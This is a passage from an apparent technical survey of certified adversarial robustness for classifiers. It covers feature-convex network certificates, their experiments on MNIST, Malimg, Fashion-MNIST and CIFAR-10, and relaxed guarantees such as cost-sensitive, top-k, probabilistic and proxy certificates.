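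The certificate needs to know how far a perturbation can move the features. Changing one input value by $\delta_i$ changes the first feature by $\delta_i$ and its absolute value by at most $|\delta_i|$. Every change therefore appears at most twice, which gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}_1(\varphi) \le 2, \qquad \mathrm{Lip}_2(\varphi) \le \sqrt{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Lip}_\infty(\varphi) \le 1.$$

### The certificate

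For a flagged input, the certified radius in any ℓp norm is

$$r_p(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\mathrm{Lip}_p(\varphi)\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_{p,*}}.$$

To prove it, write $u = \varphi(x)$ and $v = \varphi(x+\delta)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} g(v) &\ge g(u) + \nabla g(u)^\top (v-u) \\ &\ge g(u) - \|\nabla g(u)\|_{p,*}\,\|v-u\|_p \\ &\ge g(u) - \|\nabla g(u)\|_{p,*}\,\mathrm{Lip}_p(\varphi)\,\|\delta\|_p. \end{aligned}$$

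The first line is the tangent-plane bound, the second uses the dual norm and the third uses the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$. The last line is positive whenever $\|\delta\|_p < r_p(x)$, so the classifier still flags the input. At a kink, where $g$ has no gradient, the bound still holds if we use the slope of any plane that touches the graph there from below.

This is the linear classifier's formula with an extra factor for the feature map. Unlike in an ordinary network, the gradient at $x$ is enough for a proof here because the score is convex. Along any straight line in feature space, a convex score never falls faster than it does at the start, so the gradient at $x$ limits how quickly an attacker can lower it.

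Suppose an image has just two values, which give four features, and that the score is 1.2 and the gradient is $(0.5, -1, 1.5, 1)$.

| Norm limiting the attacker | Dual norm of the gradient | Lipschitz bound for φ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2/3 = 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | √4.5 ≈ 2.12 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1.2/3 = 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | 1 | 1.2/4 = 0.3 |

All three radii come from the same score and gradient, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough, whatever the threshold $\tau$.

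The formula gives somewhat smaller radii than necessary with this feature map. The first image value affects the first and third features, so changing it by $t$ lowers the tangent-plane bound by at most $(0.5 + 1.5)t = 2t$. The second value affects the other two features, so changing it by $t$ lowers the bound by at most $(1+1)t = 2t$. Using these limits, $(2, 2)$, in place of the gradient and the Lipschitz bound gives radii of 0.6, 0.42 and 0.3. In general, this calculation can double the ℓ1 radius and increase the ℓ2 radius by a factor of up to √2, with no extra passes through the network.

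Curvature also makes the radius too small. With the score $x^2 - 1$ and no feature map, the score at $x = 2$ is 3 and its slope is 4. The formula gives a radius of 0.75, but the boundary is at distance 1.

### Why the other class gets no certificate

Certifying an input that the classifier doesn't flag means proving that its score stays at or below zero, which requires an upper bound on the score. A tangent plane gives only a lower bound. With the same score, $x^2 - 1$, an input at 0.9 has a score of −0.19 and a slope of 1.8. The formula would give a radius of 0.106, but the boundary is only 0.1 away, so the certificate would be false. For an input at zero, the slope is zero and the formula gives an infinite radius, although the boundary is 1 away.

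If the network has no feature map, a slower method can certify the other class under ℓ1 by evaluating the network at every corner of the ℓ1 ball. This is enough because a convex function on the ball reaches its maximum at a corner, where the attacker has put the entire change into one input value. The ball has $2d$ corners, so checking a radius for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 evaluations. The method is impractical for ℓ∞, because that ball has $2^d$ corners.

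A designer can choose either class as the sensitive one before training. With more than two classes, the designer can use a convex score for the sensitive class and a concave score, the negative of an ICNN's output, for every other class. The sensitive class's score minus any other class's score is then convex. Each difference gives a radius, and the smallest radius is the certificate.

The tangent-plane bound doesn't work when every class has a convex score, because the difference between two convex functions can have almost any shape. *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks* (2020) describes classifiers of this kind and cites a proof that such differences can represent any piecewise linear function. This flexibility helps the classifier learn complicated boundaries.

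### The four experiments

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on four pairs of classes:

- **MNIST, 3 against 8.** These digits are harder to tell apart than most pairs. The network has two hidden layers, with 200 and 50 neurons, and no feature map.
- **Malimg.** The certified class is a mixture of 24 types of malware, and the other class is a type called Allaple.A, so neither class contains clean files. The network has the same hidden layers as the MNIST one.
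- **Fashion-MNIST, shirts against T-shirts.** The images are small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network has three convolutional layers, and the feature map made little difference.
- **CIFAR-10, cats against dogs.** The network certifies cats, using five convolutional layers and the feature map above.

Training resets negative weights to zero wherever the ICNN requires nonnegative weights. An added penalty on the size of the gradient enlarges the radii but reduces accuracy. On cats and dogs, clean accuracy fell from 72.6% without the penalty to 68.0% at the chosen strength.

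The comparison covers three kinds of randomised smoothing, Levine and Feizi's deterministic version for ℓ1, the verifier α,β-CROWN, and two kinds of Lipschitz network. One uses orthogonal layers from the Cayley transform and suits ℓ2. The other uses neurons based on ℓ∞ distance. The table gives clean accuracy at the balanced threshold $\tau^*$:

| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
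|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Smoothing, Gaussian noise | 99.8% | 98.0% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Smoothing, Laplace noise | 99.8% | 98.0% | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Smoothing, uniform noise | 99.6% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 67.2% |
| Deterministic ℓ1 smoothing | 98.4% | 98.6% | 85.8% | 73.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2% | 97.7% | 83.9% | 61.6% |
| Cayley layers | 100% | – | 87.5% | 76.1% |
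| ℓ∞-distance network | 100% | – | 79.4% | – |

The researchers didn't run the two Lipschitz networks on Malimg because of the computing time, and the ℓ∞-distance network did no better than guessing on cats and dogs. Each figure comes from at most 1,000 test inputs, so the margin of error on CIFAR-10 is about three percentage points. The feature-convex network is therefore about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the smoothed networks, but clearly less accurate than deterministic smoothing or the Cayley network.

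Pfrommer and colleagues plot certified accuracy against the radius instead of tabulating it. Under ℓ1, they report that their curves are similar to or better than every other method's on all four datasets, and only α,β-CROWN comes close. Their ℓ2 radii are generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. Under ℓ∞, their results are comparable to those of smoothing and α,β-CROWN, but the ℓ∞-distance network does much better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

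The most striking result is on Malimg, where the reported ℓ1 radii are two orders of magnitude larger than those from smoothing. The choice of noise probably explains part of this gap. The random smoothing methods used a standard deviation of 14, and at that level smoothing with uniform noise can't certify a radius above about 24 bytes, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. Deterministic smoothing kept 98.6% clean accuracy with a standard deviation of 100, which raises its limit to about 173 bytes. The random methods might have tolerated more noise as well.

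### Running times

The table gives the average time in seconds to certify one input, on an RTX A6000 graphics card.

| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Smoothing, Gaussian noise | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Deterministic ℓ1 smoothing | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| α,β-CROWN, per radius tested | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
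| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 0.14 | – | 0.12 | – |

Feature-convex certificates are more than 3,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10 and about 38,000 times faster on Malimg. The real gap is probably larger, because Pfrommer and colleagues classified only 10,000 noisy copies of each input, then computed the smoothing radius as if they had classified 100,000 with the same proportions. This cuts smoothing's running time by about 90% and inflates its radii, which are therefore strictly projections rather than certificates. When all 10,000 copies receive the same class, they support a radius of 3.20σ under Gaussian noise, but the extrapolation gives 3.81σ.

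In a summary of the work, Pfrommer claims that randomised smoothing and interval bound propagation "typically take several seconds to certify even small networks". This is wrong for plain interval bound propagation, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes, or milliseconds at most on networks of this size. The six to nine seconds in the table are for α,β-CROWN, whose tighter bounds and branching take far longer (the limit was 30 seconds), even on a network with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons. Plain interval bounds would have been fast but would probably have proved little about that network, because it was trained adversarially rather than for interval bounds. The experiments don't include a network trained with interval bounds, so they don't show how feature-convex networks compare with one.

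### What a convex classifier can fit

In a separate test on photographs, apparently run without the gradient penalty, removing the feature map $\varphi$ lowered clean accuracy from 72.6% to 60.2% when cats were the sensitive class, and from 72.4% to 66.4% when dogs were. The certified radii generally grew, because the formula no longer divides by the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$.

A convex region can separate cats from dogs in the training images, so the obvious explanation, that no such region exists, is false for these images. Pfrommer and colleagues call an ordered pair of datasets $(X_1, X_2)$ convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all of $X_2$ and none of $X_1$. For finite datasets, convex separability means that no member of $X_1$ is a weighted average of members of $X_2$. *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (2017) uses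 a similar condition that has to hold in both directions.

To check this, they searched for the weighted average of all 5,000 dog images in the CIFAR-10 training set that was closest in ℓ2 to each cat image, then did the same for each dog using the cats. Every reconstruction had an ℓ1 error of at least 52. In a typical case, the error was 295 in ℓ1 and 6.65 in ℓ2, and the largest error in a single value was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two classes are therefore convexly separable in both directions.

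Some ICNN therefore classifies every training image correctly without a feature map. The proof uses the distance from an input to the set of all weighted averages of dog images. This distance is a convex function that is zero for dog images and positive for cat images, and ICNNs can approximate any convex function from below as closely as desired.

There is also a more explicit construction. For cat $x_i$, let $p_i$ be the nearest weighted average of dogs and let $w_i = x_i - p_i$. The flat boundary halfway between $x_i$ and $p_i$, at right angles to $w_i$, has the cat on one side and every dog on the other. The network

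$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5000} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(w_i^\top \Big(x - \frac{x_i + p_i}{2}\Big)\right)$$

therefore gives every dog a score of zero and every cat a positive score. It is an ICNN with one hidden layer, 5,000 neurons and output weights of 1. Of course, it has only memorised the training set, since each neuron exists to recognise one cat.

Ordinary training does far worse. Without the feature map or random cropping and flipping of the images, the researchers' network reached 73.4% training accuracy with cats as the sensitive class and 77.2% with dogs. Its balanced test accuracies were 57.3% and 63.9%, where guessing would give 50%. They pose learning an ICNN with perfect training accuracy on cats and dogs as an open problem. The optimisation they had already run is enough to construct such a network, so the problem is interesting only if "learn" means finding it by something like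 normal training.

Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that high dimension is what makes real images convexly separable. They prove that if two datasets contain $M$ and $N$ random points, with each coordinate uniform between −1 and 1, then the datasets are convexly separable with probability 1 when the dimension $d$ is at least $M + N$. In lower dimensions the probability is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N)!}\right)^{d}.$$

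With two points in each dataset, this bound is 42% in three dimensions, and separation is certain in four. For cats and dogs, the evidence for separability is the measured reconstruction errors. The theorem doesn't explain that result, because the training set has 10,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, where the bound is below $10^{-3000}$.

Fitting the training set better might not help on new images. *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks* reports that convex networks have a smaller gap than ordinary ones between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Pfrommer and colleagues cite this as a sign that ICNNs resist overfitting. Their own network without the feature map is a poor example of this, because it fits only 73.4% of the training images and its accuracy is still 16 points lower on the test set.

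### Later work on training ICNNs

Nobody appears to have published a solution to the open problem, but two later papers address reasons why ICNNs are hard to train.

One reason is the starting weights. An ordinary network starts with weights that average zero, so the contributions to each neuron mostly cancel out. With non-negative weights they can't cancel, so the sums drift upwards from layer to layer and the neurons all respond in much the same way. In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) correct the drift with negative constants and draw the weights from a very skewed distribution. For a layer with 200 inputs, their formula gives an average weight of about 0.009 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, so most weights start close to zero and a few are much larger. Pfrommer and colleagues had drawn theirs evenly from a narrow range,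 such as 0 to 0.003, and suggested better starting weights as future work.

Hoedt and Klambauer used their starting weights to train an ICNN to the same performance as a non-convex network, without the direct connections from the input that earlier designs relied on. They did not see the generalisation benefits that *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks* reports.

Weights can also get stuck near zero during training. A common way to keep a weight non-negative is to store an unrestricted number $s$ and use $\log(1 + e^s)$ as the weight. When $s$ is −3, the gradient reaching $s$ shrinks to about 5% of its normal size, so the weight barely moves. *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (Siahkoohi, 2026) adds the output of a second network to $s$. This network reads the current batch of training examples, and its output keeps the stuck weights moving. In an image reconstruction task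 where weights got stuck, the method reached the same quality about three times sooner, but it made no difference where almost none got stuck. The main experiments cover density models, transport maps and image reconstruction, so it is unclear how much the method would improve a certified classifier.

### Other uses and later malware certificates

ICNNs have also given a one-sided guarantee for power grids, where the set of safe operating conditions really is convex. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) uses them to check whether a grid can keep operating after several components fail. The method scales the network's parameters until its predicted safe region lies entirely inside the true one, so the network may reject some safe conditions but never accepts an unsafe one. This guarantee covers every input and isn't limited to a radius around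 each one, but it is possible only because the true region has a precise mathematical description, which spam and malware lack.

Several later papers on malware use other certificates. *Case Study* (2024) applies two general verifiers, NNV and nnenum, to malware classifiers, including ones that read files as images. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) returns to smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives deterministic certificates by classifying many versions of a file, each with most of its content removed, and counting the votes. An attacker who controls only a few chunks of the file can change only a few votes. If the attacker can change at most $k$ votes, a lead of more than $2k$ guarantees that the classification stays the same. The method also covers inserted content, which a realistic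 ℓ1 radius does not.

### How far the four drawbacks go away

Feature-convex certificates are deterministic, so the same input always gets the same score and radius. The practical gain is modest, because smoothing with a very small $\alpha$ rarely issues a false certificate. A deterministic formula also doesn't guarantee correct code, as Tobler and colleagues showed for another certifier. The feature-convex proof requires every restricted weight and every scaling factor in batch normalisation to be non-negative, which is at least easy to check before deployment.

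Feature-convex networks also avoid slow certification, but narrowing the problem to one class isn't necessary for speed. Lipschitz networks certify every class in a single pass, and the Cayley network was faster than the feature-convex network on MNIST.

The method has removed the computational obstacle to certifying large feature-convex networks. The time to compute a certificate grows only in proportion to the time to make a prediction, and inputs with 262,144 values caused no difficulty in the Malimg experiment. It is less clear whether large feature-convex networks can learn hard tasks, because the ones worth certifying so far are small and mostly solve easy problems. The cats-and-dogs network has fewer than 40,000 weights and misclassifies about a third of the images, even though the test has only two classes. Lipschitz networks have reached ImageNet, but no published result brings feature-convex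 networks close to that scale.

The formula covers all the norms rather than just one, but the radii are not equally useful. Suppose there is no feature map and the gradient has $d$ entries of equal size $m$. Its dual norms are $m$ for ℓ1, $m\sqrt{d}$ for ℓ2 and $md$ for ℓ∞, so on Malimg the ℓ1 radius is 512 times the ℓ2 radius and 262,144 times the ℓ∞ radius. The norm inequalities give the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii from the ℓ1 certificate, so in this case a separate formula for each norm adds nothing. Separate formulas help when the gradient is concentrated on a few input values.

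The advantage over a network built for ℓ2 is therefore mainly in ℓ1. In the same example, an ℓ2 certificate alone would guarantee an ℓ1 radius 512 times smaller than the formula gives. A method designed for ℓ∞ can do better against faint changes to a whole photograph, as the ℓ∞-distance network did on both datasets where it worked.

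## Other ways to narrow or relax the guarantee

A standard certificate proves that no perturbation smaller than the certified radius changes the prediction. Asymmetric certification proves this only for inputs in the sensitive class. Other researchers have relaxed the guarantee by counting only some wrong answers as errors, accepting less exact answers, or covering only some of the perturbations or inputs.

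### Errors that matter more than others

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) limits the guarantee to the misclassifications that the operator considers harmful. With ten classes, a standard certificate must rule out all nine wrong labels for each input. Zhang and Evans instead have the operator fill in a cost matrix $C$, where $C_{jk}$ is the harm done if an attacker makes the classifier label an input of class $j$ as class $k$. An input of class $j$ then needs a proof only against the classes $k$ with $C_{jk} > 0$. Asymmetric certification corresponds to a two-class matrix with a single non-zero entry, such as the one for malware labelled as harmless.

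Their training builds on a linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter, which gives a lower bound $\underline{m}_{yk}(x)$ on the gap between the score of the true class $y$ and that of class $k$ anywhere in the ball. For each image, training minimises

$$L(x,y) + \beta \log\Big(1 + \sum_k C_{yk}\, e^{-\underline{m}_{yk}(x)}\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of robustness. With one entry of cost 1, a bound of −2 adds $2.13\beta$ to the loss and a bound of 2 adds $0.13\beta$. Pairs with zero cost add nothing to the loss, so the network uses no capacity on them.

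Zhang and Evans compared this with Wong and Kolter's training, which treats all errors alike. They limited ℓ∞ perturbations to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Errors that matter | Without a proof: standard training | Without a proof: cost-sensitive | Clean error: standard | Clean error: cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 read as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, any other digit read as 1 | 2.2% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
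| MNIST, odd digit read as anything else | 14.5% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, frog labelled as bird | 19.9% | 1.2% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10, dog labelled as anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% | 31.8% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, vehicle labelled as animal | 12.1% | 8.0% | 31.8% | 27.6% |

The gain is largest when only a few types of error matter. Some of the improvement in clean error probably does not come from the cost matrix, because the standard objective has no separate, tunable term for clean accuracy.

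Costs can also be numbers other than 0 and 1. Zhang and Evans consider a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. They set the cost of increasing a digit as the square of the increase, so turning a 3 into an 8 costs 25. For each image, they add up the costs of all the changes that the proof fails to rule out, then average these sums over the test set. Cost-sensitive training reduced this average from 2.25 to 0.95. The sum overstates the harm, since a forger can turn each digit into only one other digit.

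The proof still covers every perturbation in the ball, but it does not rule out errors assigned zero cost. If only misreading a 4 as a 9 has a cost, an attacker may still be able to turn a 4 into a 7. A 4 that the network already misreads as a 7 can also count as robust, because the proof concerns only the scores for 4 and 9.

### Several acceptable answers

Image search and recommendation systems often return several labels, so it may be enough to guarantee that the right one stays on the list under attack. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) proves such a guarantee for smoothed classifiers that return the $k$ labels with the most votes.

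Suppose a label has 60% of the votes and two rivals have 20% each. The usual certificate has a radius of $0.55\sigma$. To push the label out of the top two, an attacker has to raise both rivals at least to its level, and by then it can have no more than a third of the votes. Reducing a share from 60% to a third takes a shift of

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.6) - \Phi^{-1}(1/3) = 0.68$$

standard deviations, so the top-two radius is $0.68\sigma$. In general, the radius $R$ for a label with vote share $p$ solves

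$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_t) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $q_t$ is the combined share of the $t$ weakest of its $k$ strongest rivals. The left side is the lowest share to which an attack of size $R$ can reduce the label. On the right is the highest level to which the attack could raise all $t$ rivals at once. The equation has no closed solution for $k > 1$, so the algorithm finds $R$ by binary search.

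On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified the right label as the top answer for 46.6% of images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 45.2% for the top answer and 67.2% for the top three. The top-three figure for CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that always lists the same three of the ten classes would score 30%. The method saves no time, since it still uses 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

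These results certify the true label, which an operator doesn't know for a new input. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) raises this objection and shows that requiring the set of $k$ top labels to stay the same is not a satisfactory fix, because this is sometimes harder to meet than the standard guarantee. If the scores are 5, 2 and 1.9, a small perturbation can't displace the top label but may swap the other two, which changes the top-two set.

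Relaxed top-K robustness solves this by letting the network determine the size of the set. The network issues a certificate if, for some $k$ up to a limit $K$, the set of top $k$ labels is the same throughout the ball. The calculation extends the GloRo networks described earlier. Suppose a satellite image has scores of 3.0 for highway, 2.8 for river and 1.0 for forest, and no gap between two scores can change by more than 0.7 within the ball. Highway leads river by only 0.2, so the network can't certify highway alone. It can certify the set of highway and river, because both lead forest by at least 1.8.

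An operator may also want to limit which labels can share a set. Affinity robustness accepts a set only if all its labels belong to one group that the operator has approved, such as one of the 20 groups of related classes in CIFAR-100. The table gives results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. EuroSAT is a collection of satellite images in ten land-use classes.

| Dataset | Labels allowed in a certified set | Right label in a certified set | Images without a certificate |
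|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | one | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | any one class, plus highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | any three | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | one | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | up to five from one group | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | any five | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | one | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | any five | 27.7% | 44.7% |

An image counts as correct if the largest set that the network can certify contains the true label. This looser criterion accounts for only part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, the network trained for sets of up to five labels certified a single label for 5% of the images that the standard network couldn't certify. Most of its sets also make sense. For 78% of the images it certified, all the labels in the set belonged to one of the 20 groups, even though the network wasn't given those groups.

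Certification still takes little more than one forward pass, and the proof covers the whole ball if the Lipschitz bound is a true upper bound. The implementation estimates this bound by power iteration, which can give too low a value. The attacker can also choose any label in the set. Leino and Fredrikson consider this harmless when all the labels are plausible, as with an image of a road beside a river. The guarantee would be useless for a two-class filter, since a set of two labels would include both classes.

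### Most perturbations instead of all

Probabilistic robustness asks only that a random perturbation rarely changes the answer:

$$\mathbb{P}_\delta\big(f(x+\delta) = f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \rho,$$

where $\delta$ comes from a fixed distribution over the ball, often the uniform one. At $\rho = 0$ this is almost the standard guarantee, and a larger $\rho$ tolerates more failures.

Most of this work concerns training. Adding random noise to the training images minimises the average loss over perturbations, whereas adversarial training aims at the worst loss. In 2021, Rice and colleagues proposed a scale between the two,

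$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(x+\delta, y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},$$

which gives the average at $q = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $q$ grows. Suppose the loss is 10 on one perturbation in a thousand and zero on the rest. The formula gives 0.01 at $q = 1$, 0.32 at $q = 2$ and 5.0 at $q = 10$.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) also aims for robustness to most perturbations, but it objects that this quantity is hard to compute during training and that nobody knows what a given $q$ implies about robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the second objection and applies it to a related method that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation.

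A tolerance stated as a share of perturbations is easier to interpret. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) analyses a family of losses that includes $\min(p/\rho,\, 1)$, where $p$ is the share of perturbations that the classifier gets wrong. With $\rho = 0.01$, the loss is 0.1 if the classifier fails on one perturbation in a thousand, and it reaches its maximum of 1 if the classifier fails on at least one in a hundred.

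None of this stops an attacker who searches for failures, because in high dimensions the perturbations that change the prediction can make up a negligible share of the ball and still be easy to find. For example, a linear classifier for MNIST images might have 784 weights of the same magnitude $m$ and give an image a score of $196\epsilon m$. If every pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the score changes sign less than once in 40 billion tries, so the classifier passes a test with $\rho = 10^{-10}$. But an attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction lowers the score by $784\epsilon m$. Just over a quarter of that change is enough to flip the prediction, and the fast gradient sign method finds such a perturbation in one step.

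A probabilistic guarantee means only that perturbations that change the model's prediction are rare. That can be adequate for sensor noise or other disturbances that no attacker chooses. Randomised smoothing also uses random perturbations, but its certificate covers every perturbation within the certified radius.

### Most inputs instead of each

Another way to save work is to let the guarantee fail on a small share of inputs. Blohm and colleagues proposed such a guarantee in 2025, called probably approximately global robustness. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, it guarantees that an input with classifier confidence above some level $\kappa$ has, with high probability, a robust radius above a chosen size. An operator can then use the confidence score to judge robustness instead of certifying each input. The probability is over inputs from the usual distribution, so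 a confident prediction on any particular input may still not be robust.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* itself introduces proxy certificates, which replace most of the sampling in randomised smoothing with a cheap test. The operator fixes a radius $r$ and a tolerance $\gamma$, then calibrates the test once:

1. Choose a cheap score. The experiments use the network's confidence in the predicted class on one noisy copy of the input.
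2. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs like those expected in use, and run the expensive smoothing certificate on each.
3. Compute the cheap score of each input. The proxy approves an input when this score is above a threshold, and a false approval is possible only where the expensive certificate failed.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of uncertified inputs approved}}{n + 1} \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\gamma) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

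where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs.

In use, the system takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies to find the label, then uses the proxy to score one more copy. If the score is above the threshold, the system accepts the prediction. If not, it either abstains or falls back on the computationally intensive certificate.

The right-hand side in step 4 is smaller than $\gamma$ because an attacker will try to raise the score. Since the score comes from a noisy copy, the smoothing theorem limits how much a perturbation can raise the chance of approval. With $\gamma = 5\%$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 1.6% at radius 0.25 and 0.41% at radius 0.5. The left-hand side is never below $1/(n+1)$, so each radius requires a minimum number of calibration inputs $n$. Radius 0.5 needs at least 244, and radius 0.75 would need about 1,200. The experiments used 200 to 500, so the proxy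 approved nothing at radius 0.75.

On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network, a radius of 0.14 and a tolerance of 5%, the results were:

| Method | Images approved | Approved and correct | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with 2,000 copies | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 48.5% | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.4% | – | 829 |

The proxy alone reduces the work 39-fold. (The paper also quotes a factor of 1,950, which leaves out the 50 passes for the label.) The loss relative to smoothing grows with the radius. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for smoothing. A version with heavier calibration, which classifies 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input, does better at large radii. With a vision transformer, it approved 49.8% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 37.5% for the simpler version.

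The fallback is less attractive because it is only 2.4 times faster than smoothing at radius 0.14 and 1.3 times faster at 0.5. It also doesn't restore the full proof, because inputs that the proxy approves never go through the slower certificate. Confidence sequences also speed up smoothing, but they keep the guarantee for each input. The two techniques can work together.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

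The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta) \ne f(x) \text{ and the proxy approves } x+\delta\big) \le \gamma.$$

Here $x$ is a random input from the usual distribution, and $\delta$ is any perturbation of size up to $r$ that the attacker chooses. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network and the threshold and alters every input in the worst possible way. On CIFAR-10, the measured rate of false approvals stayed below the 5% tolerance even under a PGD attack designed for smoothed classifiers.

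The tolerance is a share of all inputs, not of approvals, so if the proxy approves 29% of inputs, a 5% tolerance would allow about one in six approvals to be false. The measured rates were much lower but varied between classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, 6% of approved images failed the computationally intensive certificate, compared with 12% for cats and deer. Most of the approved images that failed had scores just above the threshold.

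The more serious gap is that the guarantee only covers an attacker who starts from a random $x$ and, as the paper acknowledges, has no control over the distribution of inputs. A spammer writes the original message as well as the changes to it. Someone who knows the filter can search offline for a message that the proxy wrongly approves, then send it to a million people. The false approval rate on that spammer's mail could be close to 100% without contradicting the theorem, which only bounds the average rate over ordinary traffic. The noise is also fresh for each query, so an attacker can try again. A message with a 5% chance of false approval on each attempt has a 64% chance of being approved at least once in 20 attempts.

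Reaching a smaller tolerance of $\gamma = 0.1\%$ at radius 0.5 would take far more calibration, since the operator would have to run the computationally intensive certificate on about 46,000 inputs. The smaller tolerance would also help only on ordinary traffic, whereas the failure probability $\alpha$ of standard smoothing holds even for an input that an attacker has picked.

Proxy certificates suit tasks where nobody chooses inputs to exploit the certifier, such as auditing a large dataset or monitoring a system's robustness over time. The same limit applies to learned radius predictors that replace sampling with a second network.

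### Narrower proofs and weaker proofs

Some of these methods prove a narrower guarantee that still holds in the worst case, as asymmetric certification does. Others keep the original guarantee but allow it to fail for some perturbations or inputs.

| Guarantee | What an attacker may now do | Does it hold against a worst-case search? |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric certification | Get harmless inputs flagged | yes, for flagged inputs |
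| Cost-sensitive robustness | Cause any error with zero cost | yes, for the errors that matter |
| Top-k and relaxed top-K robustness | Choose among the labels in the set | yes, for labels outside the set |
| Probabilistic robustness | Search for a rare perturbation | no |
| Global robustness and proxy certificates | Search for a rare input | no |

(Smoothing-based certificates in the first three rows still carry the failure probability $\alpha$.)

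A narrower proof depends on knowing what attackers want. If a rival wants a shop's page flagged, or a forger profits from a digit change that the operator assigned zero cost, the certificates remain true but don't cover the attack. The operator can at least examine the assumptions about attackers' goals before deployment by reviewing the cost matrix or the approved groups of labels. A weaker proof relies instead on attackers not searching for its exceptions, which is a poor assumption in security because attackers have a strong incentive to find them.

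Narrowing the guarantee doesn't by itself make certification fast. Cost-sensitive training still used Wong and Kolter's relaxation, whose computation can grow with the square of the network's size, and top-k smoothing needs as many noisy copies of the input as ordinary smoothing. Relaxed top-K certificates are fast to compute because they come from a Lipschitz network, which was already fast to certify. Feature-convex networks are the exception, because their speed depends on a simple formula that works only for the sensitive class.
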